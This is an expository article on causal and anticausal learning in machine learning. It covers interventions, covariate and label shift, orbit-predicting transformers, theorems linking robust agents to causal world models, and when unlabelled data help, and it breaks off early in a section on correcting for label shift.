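# Causal and Predictive Learning, Anticausal Data, and Inferring Character from Action

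## Causes, effects and the direction of prediction

In machine learning, causal learning means predicting an effect from its cause, such as the average temperature at a weather station from the station's altitude. Anticausal learning means predicting a cause from its effect, such as a disease from its symptoms. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues argued in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) that the direction helps determine how hard a prediction problem is. The distinction also applies outside machine learning. For example, people who judge someone's motives from their actions are inferring a cause from its effects.

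### Prediction from examples

Most of the models in question come from supervised learning. A developer collects examples that pair an input X with the correct output Y (a photograph and the word "dog", say), and an algorithm adjusts a function until its outputs closely match the examples. The function approximates the conditional probability P(Y|X), the probability of each possible output for a given input. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021) mentions two typical questions, how likely a particular image is to contain a dog and how likely heart failure is for a patient with a certain blood pressure and other measurements. With enough examples, a model can answer both well even if nothing in it corresponds to the way a heart fails.

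The phrase "with enough examples" assumes that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every training pair comes independently from one fixed distribution P(X, Y) and that the cases the model meets in use come from the same distribution. The developer wants a small average error on future cases but cannot compute it without knowing P(X, Y), so the developer uses the average error on the training examples as an estimate. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) describes the conditions under which this estimate is good. The sample has to be large relative to the flexibility of the functions the algorithm can choose from. Otherwise, the algorithm may choose a function that fits the training data perfectly but fails on new cases, like one that reproduces a whole telephone directory but cannot predict the number for a new name.

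The i.i.d. assumption also has to hold, and outside benchmarks it often doesn't. A vision system trained on images that almost always show cows in pastures may miss a cow on a beach.

### Storks, births and interventions

A deliberate action can also break the i.i.d. assumption. The standard illustration comes from *Storks Deliver Babies (p = 0.008)* (Matthews, 2000), which found a highly significant correlation between stork populations and human birth rates in 17 European countries. The correlation is 0.62, according to the website Priceonomics, and if storks and births were unrelated, a value at least that high would occur by chance about once in 125 times. Matthews meant the article as a lesson in statistics, and in his conclusion, reproduced in the blog post *The Story Theory*, he calls the relationship "causally nonsensical".

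Schölkopf and colleagues accept that the number of storks could help a model predict the birth rate well. They then imagine politicians asking whether a country could raise its birth rate by adding storks. The politicians cannot get the answer from the model, however accurate it is, because its accuracy holds for countries whose stork populations came about in the usual way, and a country that imports storks is no longer one of them.

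At least three causal stories could explain the correlation between storks and births. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or a third factor such as economic development might affect both. Schölkopf and colleagues (2021) point out that all three can generate the same distributions over the two variables. Without additional assumptions, further observation of storks and births alone therefore can't show which story is true.

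The smallest model that can express what is missing has a cause C, an effect E and a noise term N, which stands for everything else that influences E:

E = φ(C, N)

Here φ is a fixed function, and N is statistically independent of C, so the value of the cause gives no information about the noise. Together φ and the noise determine P(E|C), the probability of each effect for a given cause. The word "mechanism" covers both φ and P(E|C). If economic development influenced both C and E, N would include part of that influence and vary with C, so the model would be wrong. This is probably why the model doesn't fit storks and births.

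Unlike an ordinary algebraic equation, the equation has a direction. One can sometimes solve it for C, but the result does not describe how C comes about. The direction shows up under an intervention, which sets a variable from outside and overrides whatever normally determines it. Observation only records the variable's value. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(C := c) to distinguish intervention from observation.

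A numerical example from Schölkopf and von Kügelgen shows how observing a variable differs from setting it. Let E = 3C + N, where the cause C and the noise N both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If C is 1, E will scatter around 3 whether someone set C to that value or only observed it, provided C and E have no common cause. But the two differ when predicting C from E. Observing E = 5 raises the expected value of C from 0 to 1.5, whereas forcing E to 5 cuts E off from C and leaves the expected value of C at 0.

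A common cause creates the same difference between observing a variable and setting it, even when the variable is measured before the outcome it is used to predict. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen show this with invented data on two genes whose activity correlates equally strongly with some trait of an organism. Gene A influences the trait, while gene B only shares a cause with it. A biologist who only measures activity can predict the trait equally well from either gene. But knocking out gene A reduces the trait, while knocking out gene B leaves it unchanged.

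### Which way the prediction runs

People often confuse two questions about a model: whether it has captured the mechanism or only predicts well on data like its training data, and whether it predicts from cause to effect or from effect to cause. Answering one does not answer the other. A program that predicts a crystal's conductivity from its structure works in the causal direction, but it may only have fitted a curve to the crystals in its training set. A physician who infers an infection from a fever works in the anticausal direction, but may do so by knowing how the infection produces the fever.

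Papers use the term "causal learning" in different senses. *On the Role of Priors in Bayesian Causal Learning* (2025), also the source of the crystal example, defines it as "learning the effect from a cause, or learning the mechanism" between them, so the term covers both questions. In the 2021 paper by Schölkopf and colleagues, it means building a model of what interventions and other changes would do, whichever way a prediction runs. The 2012 paper uses it only for the direction of prediction. The opposite term, "anticausal", belongs to this last sense and is still in use. *Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2025) describes the anticausal setting as one where the labels cause the features.

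Schölkopf and colleagues use the prediction of splice sites from DNA as an example of the causal direction. When a cell uses a gene, it copies the DNA into RNA, cuts out certain stretches and joins up the rest. The splice sites are where it cuts. The cell's splicing machinery responds to the sequence, so the sequence is the cause and the pattern of cuts is the effect. A model that predicts splice sites from DNA therefore predicts effect from cause. The basic machinery has plausibly stayed stable in evolution while the sequences diverged, so Schölkopf and colleagues hope that a model of it would hold up better when the sequences change.

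Recognising a handwritten digit runs in the opposite direction, from effect to cause. A person intends to write a 7, and the intention sets off movements that leave an image on the paper. The model receives the image and has to name the digit. *Generalization in anti-causal learning* (Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf, 2018) describes the cause more precisely as a state of the writer's brain. The label "7" groups together all the brain states that amount to intending a 7, with or without a dash through the stem. The model has to recover only this coarse property of the cause, which can be far easier than recovering the cause in detail.

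The direction depends on how the data were produced, so the images alone do not determine it. The 2021 paper by Schölkopf and colleagues shows this with the same digits. If an experimenter gives a writer a list of digits to write, the labels cause the images and the task is anticausal. If the writer picks the digits and records each one alongside its image, the label and the image are both effects of the writer's choice. If someone looks at finished images and types in what they show, the images cause the labels and the task is causal.

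Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, offer a practical test for telling causal from anticausal prediction: whether editing the image beforehand could have changed the label. For example, retouching a photograph of a skin lesion would not change the biopsy result, so a model that predicts biopsy results from photographs works anticausally, from the visible lesion back to the disease. But a doctor's visual verdict of "benign", "suspicious" or "malignant" could well change with the retouching, so a model that predicts this verdict works causally.

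The test does not settle every case. A radiologist's report may seem to depend on the scan alone when the radiologist had also read the patient's blood tests, and Castro and colleagues concede that there may be no single correct answer. Other tasks clearly involve both directions. *Semi-supervised learning, causality, and the conditional cluster assumption* (von Kügelgen, Mey and colleagues, 2019) considers predicting a disease from both its causes (risk factors) and its effects (symptoms).

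### Covariate shift and label shift

A distribution shift is any difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on. If everything about the data could change at once, training would be useless, so researchers study shifts in which some part stays fixed. Two of these shifts correspond to the two directions of prediction.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the rule from input to output, P(Y|X), stays the same. For example, weather stations in Austria and Switzerland stand at different altitudes, but the physics that makes high places cold is the same in both countries, so the true relation between altitude and temperature is the same or very nearly so. A fitted model may still need adjusting, because, as Schölkopf and colleagues warn, learning from limited data favours simple functions that fit well where the training inputs were common.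 A curve that fits the valleys can be inaccurate on the summits.

In label shift, the frequency of the predicted cause, P(Y), changes, but the way it produces its effects, P(X|Y), stays the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a hospital that trains a pneumonia detector on chest X-rays in August, when 0.1 percent of the patients in the data have the disease. In January the detector classifies 5 percent of patients as having pneumonia. The disease may look the same on an X-ray as it did in August but have become more common. The true rate may even be above 5 percent, because a model trained when the disease was rare will tend to classify doubtful cases as negative.

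Label shift changes the answer the model should give, even though the mechanism stays the same. Suppose the detector's only input is whether the patient coughs, and that 90 percent of pneumonia patients cough, compared with 10 percent of everyone else (these numbers are made up). If 0.1 percent of patients have pneumonia, fewer than one in a hundred of those who cough have it. If 5 percent have pneumonia and the coughing rates stay the same, about a third of those who cough have it.

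Lipton and colleagues credit the 2012 paper with matching covariate shift to causal learning and label shift to anticausal learning. This matching assumes that how often a cause occurs and how it produces its effect can change separately. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) likewise recommends assuming label shift when the label causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) lists prior probability shift and target shift as other names for label shift, and Castro and colleagues call it prevalence shift in medical imaging.

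Many real changes fit neither definition. Two hospitals may grade the same scans by different standards, which changes P(Y|X) in a causal task. A disease may also affect the anatomy differently in a new population, which changes P(X|Y) in an anticausal task. According to Castro and colleagues, correcting for such shifts requires either strong further assumptions or labelling some of the data again.

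### Motive, situation and action

Human action resembles the digit example, with a second cause added. A motive M and a situation S together cause an action A, so that A = φ(M, S, N). For example, a clerk might stay at the office until 9 p.m. because she cares about the work or because her manager is standing in the doorway. Someone who used her motives and circumstances to predict when she would go home would be predicting in the causal direction. Her colleagues usually reason in the opposite direction. They see that she stayed, know part of the situation, and want to know why she did it.

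Kilbertus and colleagues list inferring personal characteristics from behaviour among the common anticausal tasks, along with recognising objects in images. It is harder than reading digits in at least two ways. First, when a clerk stays late at work, there are two possible motives, and either might have been enough to keep her there. Second, correct labels are harder to obtain. An experimenter can ask someone to write a 7 and so know the image's correct label, but hardly anyone can assign a clerk her motive, and the reason she gives the next morning may not be why she stayed.

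## Predicting an effect and learning its mechanism

A model that predicts effects from causes works in the same direction as the mechanism, but it can be very accurate without having learned the mechanism. Vladimir Vapnik, one of the founders of statistical learning theory, distinguished imitating a mechanism from identifying it, and Kilbertus and colleagues adopt his terms. A model imitates a mechanism when its outputs match the mechanism's on inputs like those in the training data. It identifies the mechanism when the function it has learned is approximately the mechanism itself, and so also holds for other inputs.

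### Imitating and identifying

Imitation is enough for weak generalisation, which means predicting correctly on new cases from the training distribution. With enough data, the training inputs cover every region where inputs occur, so the model only has to interpolate. Strong generalisation means predicting correctly outside those regions, and there is no particular reason to expect this from a model that only imitates. The usual guarantees of learning theory concern imitation. Identifying the mechanism is typically an ill-posed problem, in which a small change in the data can produce a very different answer.

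A function can predict an effect perfectly and still misrepresent its mechanism. Suppose a gardener gives each tomato plant W litres of water and F spoonfuls of fertiliser, always one spoonful per litre. The plants grow 2 cm per litre of water, and the fertiliser does nothing. The functions 2W, 2F and W + F all predict growth perfectly, both on the training data and on any plant the gardener tends later. But if a neighbour gives a plant 3 litres of water and no fertiliser, the functions predict 6 cm, 0 cm and 3 cm. A million more plants from the same gardener would not show which function is right. If the gardener never gives a plant more than 5 litres, those plants also would not show what happens above that amount.

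When the data don't settle which input causes an effect, the model's attribution depends on the learning algorithm. Pichler and Hartig (2023), in *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?*, simulated 1,000 observations with two strongly correlated inputs (correlation 0.9), only one of which affected the outcome. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, attributed part of the effect to the other input. A plain neural network made almost no such error, but adding dropout, a common technique that switches off random parts of the network during training, introduced it.

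Pichler and Hartig also simulated a study that predicts lung cancer from smoking, diet and lung volume. Models with all three inputs predicted best on new cases from the same study. Models with only smoking and diet predicted better in a simulated randomised trial, where smoking no longer varied with lung volume or with the participants' finances. The models with all three inputs did worse there because lung volume was a common effect of other variables, and including it distorted the estimated effect of smoking. A developer who chose a model by its accuracy in the original study would have picked the less accurate one for the trial.

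Kilbertus and colleagues nevertheless expect strong generalisation in the causal direction (the reverse direction can be much harder, since even simple functions can have complicated inverses). They rely on two premises. The first is the independence of cause and mechanism, which means that P(E|C) stays the same when the distribution of C changes. The second, which they call an "intuitive belief", is that natural mechanisms are continuous and simple enough for a model to find them when it fits the data. The garden satisfies the first premise, because water acts on tomatoes in the same way whoever pours it. But this only guarantees that there is a stable mechanism to find, and experiments are needed to tell whether a given model has found it.

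### A transformer that predicts orbits

Planetary motion suits such an experiment because its mechanism is well established. Johannes Kepler described the orbits as ellipses and could predict them very accurately. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of force that also applies to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, would also go from predicting orbits to learning the law behind them. The task runs in the causal direction, since a planet's position and velocity, together with the sun's mass, determine where it goes next.

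The training data consisted of 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one to ten planets, written as sequences of coordinates (20 billion tokens). A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next position. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions explained more than 99.99 percent of the variance. Its squared error for predictions one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the squared error from repeating the last position.

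Vafa and colleagues then tested how the transformer would handle a new task with very little data. They reasoned that a learner's guesses about cases the data leave open reveal which functions it favours. They made 100 datasets of 100 examples each, in which the output was a simple function of a planet's Newtonian state (masses, relative positions and relative velocities), and fine-tuned the transformer (trained it a little further) on each one. If the transformer had organised its predictions around that state, it should have given similar outputs for planets in similar states. Instead, it often gave different outputs for similar states and similar outputs for very different ones.

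In a more direct test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer on the true forces at 1 percent of the points in our solar system's orbits, and it predicted the remaining forces poorly. They also fine-tuned it on the size of the force in thousands of other systems and used symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula, to summarise its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), did not contain the distance. A simple comparison method given the true state recovered Newton's law all five times.

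Experiments with the board game Othello suggest how a model can predict so well while learning so little of the mechanism. Transformers and other sequence models trained on lists of moves almost always proposed legal ones. But when researchers fine-tuned a model to output the whole board, it often produced a wrong board with exactly the same legal moves as the true one. Different boards can allow the same moves, and training on moves alone does little to teach a model to tell them apart.

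### Objections to the orbit test

A heavy planet and a light one follow nearly the same path around a much heavier sun, so the transformer could hardly have learned the planet's mass, which is one of the quantities in the force law. This explains at most part of its failure. In the test on our solar system, Vafa and colleagues scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit equalled 1, which removes the planet's mass, and the predictions were still poor. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion depends on both masses, and the resulting formula was F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

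A more serious objection is that fine-tuning changes the network it is supposed to measure. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment but kept the trained network frozen and fitted only a linear readout, a weighted sum of the network's internal activations, to predict the physical quantity. On systems outside the training range, this kind of readout recovered the inverse-square law, with correlations above 0.90. Methods that adapt the network could lower the correlation to about 0.05. During fine-tuning, the network had stopped using speed and distance, which change along an orbit, and relied instead on constants such as mass.

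So the original network probably contained more information about the physics than the first test suggested. But fine-tuning isn't always so destructive. In one of the fluid simulations that Internò and colleagues studied, a fully fine-tuned network reached a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.83 for the frozen one. A successful readout also shows only that the information is present in the network. Vafa and colleagues had already pointed out that many quantities may be readable from the same activations, and that the readout cannot show which of them the network uses to make predictions.

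Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the transformer's failure to its design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own randomly initialised code, so at the start of training the codes for neighbouring positions were no more alike than those for distant ones. Even after training, the codes reflected the true coordinates only roughly (R² of about 0.86). Liu and colleagues argue that a network without a good map of space cannot compute distances, let alone forces. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that forces could be read out from the frozen network, unless later layers repair the map.

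Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates, added noise during training to keep errors from building up, and varied how many past positions the transformer could use. With a long history, the transformer fitted an ellipse to the past positions and continued the curve, as Kepler might have done. When it could use only the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of Newtonian forces.

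Both methods predict undisturbed orbits, but their predictions would differ after an intervention. If a passing rocket pushed the planet, a model that continued the old ellipse would be wrong, while one that computed the force from the planet's new position and velocity could still be right. The researchers restricted the network to recent positions because they knew that applying Newton's law requires no longer history. Their result therefore supports the view that accurate prediction alone does not determine which mechanism a model learns, though it shows that a general-purpose network can learn the right one with modest help.

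### Why adapting to change requires a causal model

Richens and Everitt (2024) give a mathematical argument on the other side in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They prove that an agent that performs well under enough distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. The agent observes some variables and makes a decision, and its payoff depends on the decision and the environment. Its regret is how far its expected payoff falls below the best possible. Ordinary classification fits this description, with the predicted label as the decision.

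The shifts are local interventions and random mixtures of them. A local intervention sets a variable to a fixed value or transforms it without regard to the other variables. If the agent decides optimally under all these shifts, someone who knows the payoff function and sees only the agent's decisions can reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that influences the payoff. If the agent has a small regret, the reconstruction has an error that grows in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may be missing.

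An invented example shows how an agent's decisions can reveal a mechanism. An agent bets on whether a lamp is on, without seeing it. When someone sets a switch to "up", the lamp lights with an unknown probability p. An experimenter announces that she will set the switch to "up" with probability q and otherwise force the lamp off. The lamp will then be on with probability qp, so a good agent bets on "on" only when qp is above one half. If the agent changes its bet at q = 0.625, then p = 0.8. The experimenter repeats the procedure with the switch set to "down". If p is below one half, she forces the lamp on instead of off. If p differs between the two settings, the switch affects the lamp. If the lamp controlled the switch, setting the switch would not affect the lamp.

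The proof depends on several premises, and ordinary training meets some of them much better than others.

The most demanding premise is the range of shifts the agent must handle: every mixture of local interventions on every relevant variable, including variables it never observes. Training and testing on i.i.d. data involve no shift, so even a perfect score is no evidence of the required competence. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. To assess these patients well without retraining, the doctor has to know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer shifts to have partial causal knowledge, but their theorem does not cover that case.

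The theorem also assumes that the agent knows which shift has occurred. Users seldom tell a deployed model this, but the assumption makes the theorem stronger, because it also covers agents that cope without the information, since they could ignore it if they had it. An agent with a causal model can also estimate the shift for itself. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes a planner that keeps a joint estimate of the state of the world and the intervention that changed it.

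The proof also assumes that the decision does not alter the part of the environment that determines the payoff. This is true for a program that labels X-rays, but not for a robot or a doctor choosing a treatment. Richens and Everitt expected the proof to extend to such cases. *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, a later paper cited in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, makes this extension, according to its title.

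The remaining conditions are mild. The best decision must depend on the distribution, since otherwise the agent would not need a model. The theorem also excludes a negligible set of finely tuned environments, such as one where a variable changes the spread of an outcome but not its average.

One could object that the premises contain most of the conclusion, because an agent that decides optimally under every intervention already has a great deal of interventional knowledge. Richens and Everitt acknowledge that the agent's decisions are a kind of interventional data. They are surprised by how much follows from those decisions, since responses in a single decision reveal even the relations between hidden variables.

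The theorem also doesn't explain how a learner could acquire this competence from observations, and it implies that often a learner can't. As with the storks and births, a set of X-rays with diagnoses, however large, generally fits either causal direction. A training method would have to work out the causal direction to guarantee good performance under both covariate shift and label shift, so no method can guarantee this without further assumptions or data.

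### From new environments to new goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the agent's goals. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes the meaning of "world model" as "surprisingly ambiguous", since researchers use the term for video generators and learned simulators as well as for models of dynamics. In the 2024 theorem it meant a causal model, but in the 2025 theorem it means an estimate of the transition probabilities P(s′|s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′.

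The environment has a finite number of states, all reachable from one another, and its transition probabilities never change. The agent sees the state completely and does not randomise. It can pursue any goal built from sequences of up to n subgoals, and it succeeds with at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability. From its choices alone, one can then estimate every transition probability P with an error of at most

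√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For example, if P = 0.5 and the agent succeeds at least 90 percent as often as the best possible agent, the error is at most about 0.11 for goals with 50 subgoals and about 0.03 for goals with 500.

The proof again derives a probability from the point where the agent changes its choice. For example, the agent will take action a in state s 100 times, and must commit with its first move to reaching s′ either at most k times or more than k times. If the true probability of reaching s′ is 0.7, a good agent switches from "more than k" to "at most k" when k is near 70.

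How much of this applies to ordinary training depends on the task, because the result assumes a finite, unchanging and fully visible environment. A board game fits that description much better than a hospital does. The result also requires reliable success on all goals, which real agents can't meet, but Richens and colleagues found that they could relax this requirement. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, their trained agents failed completely at some goals, but the average error in the recovered probabilities was still low, and it fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

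The length of the agent's goals matters more. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action can be optimal even if its choices carry no information about the transition probabilities. For agents with longer goals, their theorem shows that the agents' behaviour encodes a world model, but not that they plan with it.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that randomise (provided δ is below one half) and to environments that the agent only partly observes. Goals with two alternatives are enough for agents that do not randomise.

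Oddly, the extension holds even in a world where every state looks the same, because the goals refer to the hidden states. After its first move the agent can wander at random, and it needs knowledge only to judge in advance which of two outcomes is more likely. Cifuentes concedes that if the goals refer to what the agent can observe, an agent in such a world can be optimal without knowing anything about it. Anyone who applies the theorem to a real system therefore has to ask whether the system's training rewarded success in the world or only success that showed up in its observations.

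Even the full transition model may not answer every causal question. Suppose each state consists of two variables, X and Y, and X influences Y within a single time step. The transition probabilities will usually fit Y influencing X equally well. An agent can plan for any goal without knowing the direction of influence as long as the environment stays the same, but the direction matters if someone intervenes on X. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an old one.

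### How wide a range of changes

The orbit experiment does not contradict the theorems, because the transformer never had to meet their premises. Its solar systems varied in mass, size and shape, but the planets always moved undisturbed, so the training did not penalise a method that works only for undisturbed planets. By the 2025 definition, one could even credit the transformer with a good world model, since it predicted the next position very accurately. But Vafa and colleagues were looking for a representation that would also be useful for questions outside the training task.

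On this view, how much of a mechanism a learner must acquire depends on how many kinds of change it must handle. Some predictors now train on a very wide range of mechanisms. In *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?*, Weckstein, Dahabreh and colleagues (2026) tested TabPFN, a network pretrained on millions of artificial datasets from many causal models. They used its predictions in standard statistical formulas for a treatment's average effect. In their harder simulation, its estimates were off by less than 10 percent on average, compared with about 15 percent for the best conventional method. With 5,000 observations, the error fell below 2 percent.

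That is good evidence that broad training improves the predictions that causal estimates depend on. But the simulated data included information on every variable that influenced both treatment and outcome, and the formulas rather than the network turned the predictions into effect estimates. If an important common cause had been missing, more accurate predictions would not have removed the bias.

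Training environments also need to vary in the right way, however many there are. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical sepsis model that works at one hospital and fails at another where the inputs have a different distribution. The investigators try the usual correction for covariate shift, which gives more weight to training cases that resemble the new patients, but it barely helps. The second hospital turns out to use different monitors, which give different readings for the same patient, so the remedy is to calibrate the equipment. Training on twenty hospitals would not have prepared the model for this if all twenty had used the same monitors.

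## What changes when a cause is predicted from its effect

To predict an effect from its cause, we need P(E|C), which is the mechanism itself. Predicting a cause from its effect instead requires P(C|E), which depends on both the mechanism and how common each cause is. The theory of anticausal learning describes how this difference affects learning from data.

### Independence of cause and mechanism

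The theory assumes that cause and mechanism are independent. Schölkopf and colleagues wrote in 2012 that P(C) and P(E|C) contain no information about each other, so a change in one is no reason to expect a change in the other. They consider this plausible for a natural mechanism that "does not care what we feed into it".

Marx and Vreeken (2021), in *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect*, illustrate the assumption with altitude and temperature. Lifting a city into the air would change its altitude, and the usual physics would still predict its new temperature. Turning on every heater in the city would change its temperature but not its altitude, so the old rule for guessing altitude from temperature would fail. *Causal Inference by Stochastic Complexity* (2017) uses the example of solar power. More efficient cells change how much power a given amount of sunlight produces,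 but they don't change the sunlight. It is hard to think of an action that changes the distribution of power without also changing what a given output implies about the sunlight.

The assumption is less plausible when people adjust a mechanism to suit its input, as when a laboratory makes a test more sensitive during an epidemic. Selective data can also violate it. If a hospital admits only people with severe symptoms, its records will overstate both how common the disease is and how severe its symptoms usually are.

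"Independence" can't have its usual statistical meaning here, because P(C) and P(E|C) are fixed objects and do not vary from case to case. Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, define it through the length of descriptions instead. The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Two objects are independent in this sense if knowing the shortest program for one does not help anyone write a shorter program for the other. For a cause and its mechanism, this gives

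K(P(C, E)) = K(P(C)) + K(P(E|C)), up to a constant.

The constant does not depend on the distributions. The equation means that the shortest description of the whole system consists of separate descriptions of the cause and the mechanism.

One could also describe the same system by P(E) and P(C|E). That description is valid too, so it can't be shorter than the shortest one, and therefore

K(P(C)) + K(P(E|C)) ≤ K(P(E)) + K(P(C|E)), again up to a constant.

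The reverse description, which gives P(E) and P(C|E), is usually longer because its two parts repeat some of the same information. The probability of an effect e is P(e) = Σ P(e|c)P(c), summed over all causes c, and Bayes' rule gives P(c|e) = P(e|c)P(c)/P(e). Both formulas contain the mechanism, P(E|C), and the distribution of the cause, P(C), so P(E) and P(C|E) generally carry information about each other.

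In principle, a researcher could use the inequality to find out which of two variables is the cause. No program can compute K in general, so researchers instead choose a class of models and count the bits needed to describe a model and then the data given that model. Marx and Vreeken proved that the description of the data has the same expected length in both directions (the entropy of the joint distribution), so the difference comes entirely from the models.

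Sometimes the direction makes no difference. In the earlier example E = 3C + N, with C and N both normal with variance 1, we can also write C = 0.3E + M, where M is normal noise independent of E with variance 0.1. The two equations are equally simple and fit the same data. *When few labeled target data suffice* (2025) shows that this holds for linear models with normal noise and several inputs, and that the two directions differ only when an intervention changes something. For example, if an intervention raises the variance of C from 1 to 4, E = 3C + N remains correct, but the coefficient in the reverse equation rises from 0.3 to about 0.32.

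### An additive example

Schölkopf and colleagues use another simple mechanism, X = Y + N, to show how complicated the reverse direction can be. The cause Y and the noise N are independent and uniform. Let Y range from −1 to 1 and N from −0.5 to 0.5. Predicting the effect is easy because the average of X for a given Y, written E(X|Y), is Y. Its graph is a straight line, and X always lies within 0.5 of it.

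In the other direction, an observed value x could have come from any Y within 0.5 of x, provided that Y lies between −1 and 1. If x is between −0.5 and 0.5, the proviso makes no difference. The possible causes run from x − 0.5 to x + 0.5 and are equally likely, so their average is x and the graph of E(Y|X) has slope 1. If x is above 0.5, the possible causes run only from x − 0.5 to 1, and

E(Y|X = x) = (x − 0.5 + 1)/2 = x/2 + 1/4.

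The slope is now 1/2, and by symmetry it is also 1/2 when x is below −0.5. The uncertainty also varies with x. When x = 0, the cause can be anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5, but when x = 1.4, it can only be between 0.9 and 1.

These bends depend on the distribution of the cause. If Y ranged from −2 to 2, the mechanism would still be X = Y + N, but E(Y|X) would bend at −1.5 and 1.5. At x = 1.2, a model trained on the old data would predict 0.85 instead of the correct 1.2. Schölkopf and colleagues therefore recommend modelling P(X|Y) and then using Bayes' rule to obtain P(Y|X).

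The example also shows how P(E) and P(C|E) share information. The probability density of X is flat between −0.5 and 0.5, then falls linearly to zero at −1.5 and 1.5. E(Y|X) bends at −0.5 and 0.5, where the flat part of the density ends. A researcher who knew the noise was additive could therefore find the bends from measurements of X alone. The distribution of Y, which is flat throughout, contains no information about how Y produces X.

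The spread of the errors can show which variable is the cause. The errors around E(X|Y), which predicts the effect X from the cause Y, have the same spread for every Y, but the errors around E(Y|X) shrink towards the ends of X's range. Except in special cases, such as the linear model with normal noise, a model with additive, independent noise fits in at most one direction.

### Which data help in which direction

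Covariate shift goes with causal prediction, and label shift with anticausal prediction, because the mechanism is independent of the distribution of the cause and can stay the same when that distribution changes. A change in the distribution of the effect is harder to interpret. If a network of weather stations starts to record lower temperatures, it may have added stations in the mountains, or the climate may have cooled. Even if only the stations had changed, label shift would be the wrong assumption for predicting temperature from altitude, because a reading of 5 degrees would now come from a high station more often than before.

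When a model predicts a cause Y from its effect X, P(X) may change because the frequency of the causes changed or because the mechanism that produces the effect changed. Either would usually change P(Y|X) as well. A developer who assumes covariate shift, in which P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not, would keep using the old rule when it no longer holds.

The theory also makes a prediction about semi-supervised learning, in which a model learns from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled inputs. The unlabelled inputs can improve only the estimate of P(X). In the causal direction, P(X) contains no information about P(Y|X), so Schölkopf and colleagues conclude that the unlabelled inputs are useless. For example, a thousand more altitudes without temperatures do not show how fast the air cools with height.

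In the anticausal direction, unlabelled inputs can help. Suppose a clinic has the body temperatures of ten thousand patients but knows whether they had an infection for only ten of them. If the temperatures form one cluster around 37 degrees and another around 39, the boundary between healthy and infected patients probably lies in the gap, and the ten labels show which cluster is which. Common assumptions in semi-supervised learning are that points in the same cluster share a label, or that the boundary between labels runs through a region with few points. These assumptions connect P(X) with P(Y|X), a connection that independence rules out in the causal direction.

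Wu, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *On Causality in Domain Adaptation and Semi-Supervised Learning*, expressed the argument as learning rates. A learner has m labelled examples from an old setting and n unlabelled inputs from the new one. They measured its performance by excess risk, which is its expected loss in the new setting minus the lowest possible expected loss. In the table, k is the number of parameters in the mechanism.

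| Direction | What differs in the new setting | Old labelled data | New unlabelled data | Excess risk shrinks in proportion to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause to effect | nothing, or only the causes | help | do not help | k/m |
| Cause to effect | the mechanism | do not help | do not help | does not shrink to zero |
| Effect to cause | nothing | help | help | (k + 1)/(m + n) |
| Effect to cause | only the frequency of the causes | help | help | 1/n + k/(m + n) |
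| Effect to cause | only the mechanism | help | help | k/n + 1/(m + n) |
| Effect to cause | both | do not help | help | (k + 1)/n |

The rates follow from how many parameters the learner has to estimate and how many examples can be used for each. Under label shift, for example, the new frequency of the causes is one parameter, and it can be estimated only from the new data. The k parameters of the mechanism are the same in both settings, so all m + n examples can be used to estimate them.

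Wu and colleagues assume that the learner knows the general form of the distributions and has to estimate only their parameters. Without that knowledge, a developer may fit too simple a curve, and unlabelled inputs can then show where the fit matters most, even in the causal direction. In the anticausal direction, the last row of the table depends on the assumption, because two clusters of patients do not by themselves show which cluster is ill. Unlabelled data can suffice only if the assumed form of the distributions determines this. Whether the predicted asymmetry appears in real datasets has to be tested separately.

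### Correcting for label shift

Under label shift, a developer can update a model without new labels. Suppose a test flags 90 percent of ill people and 10 percent of healthy people. If the share of people who are ill falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, the chance that someone who tests positive is ill falls from 50 percent (90 of 180 positives per 1,000 people) to about 8 percent (9 of 108).

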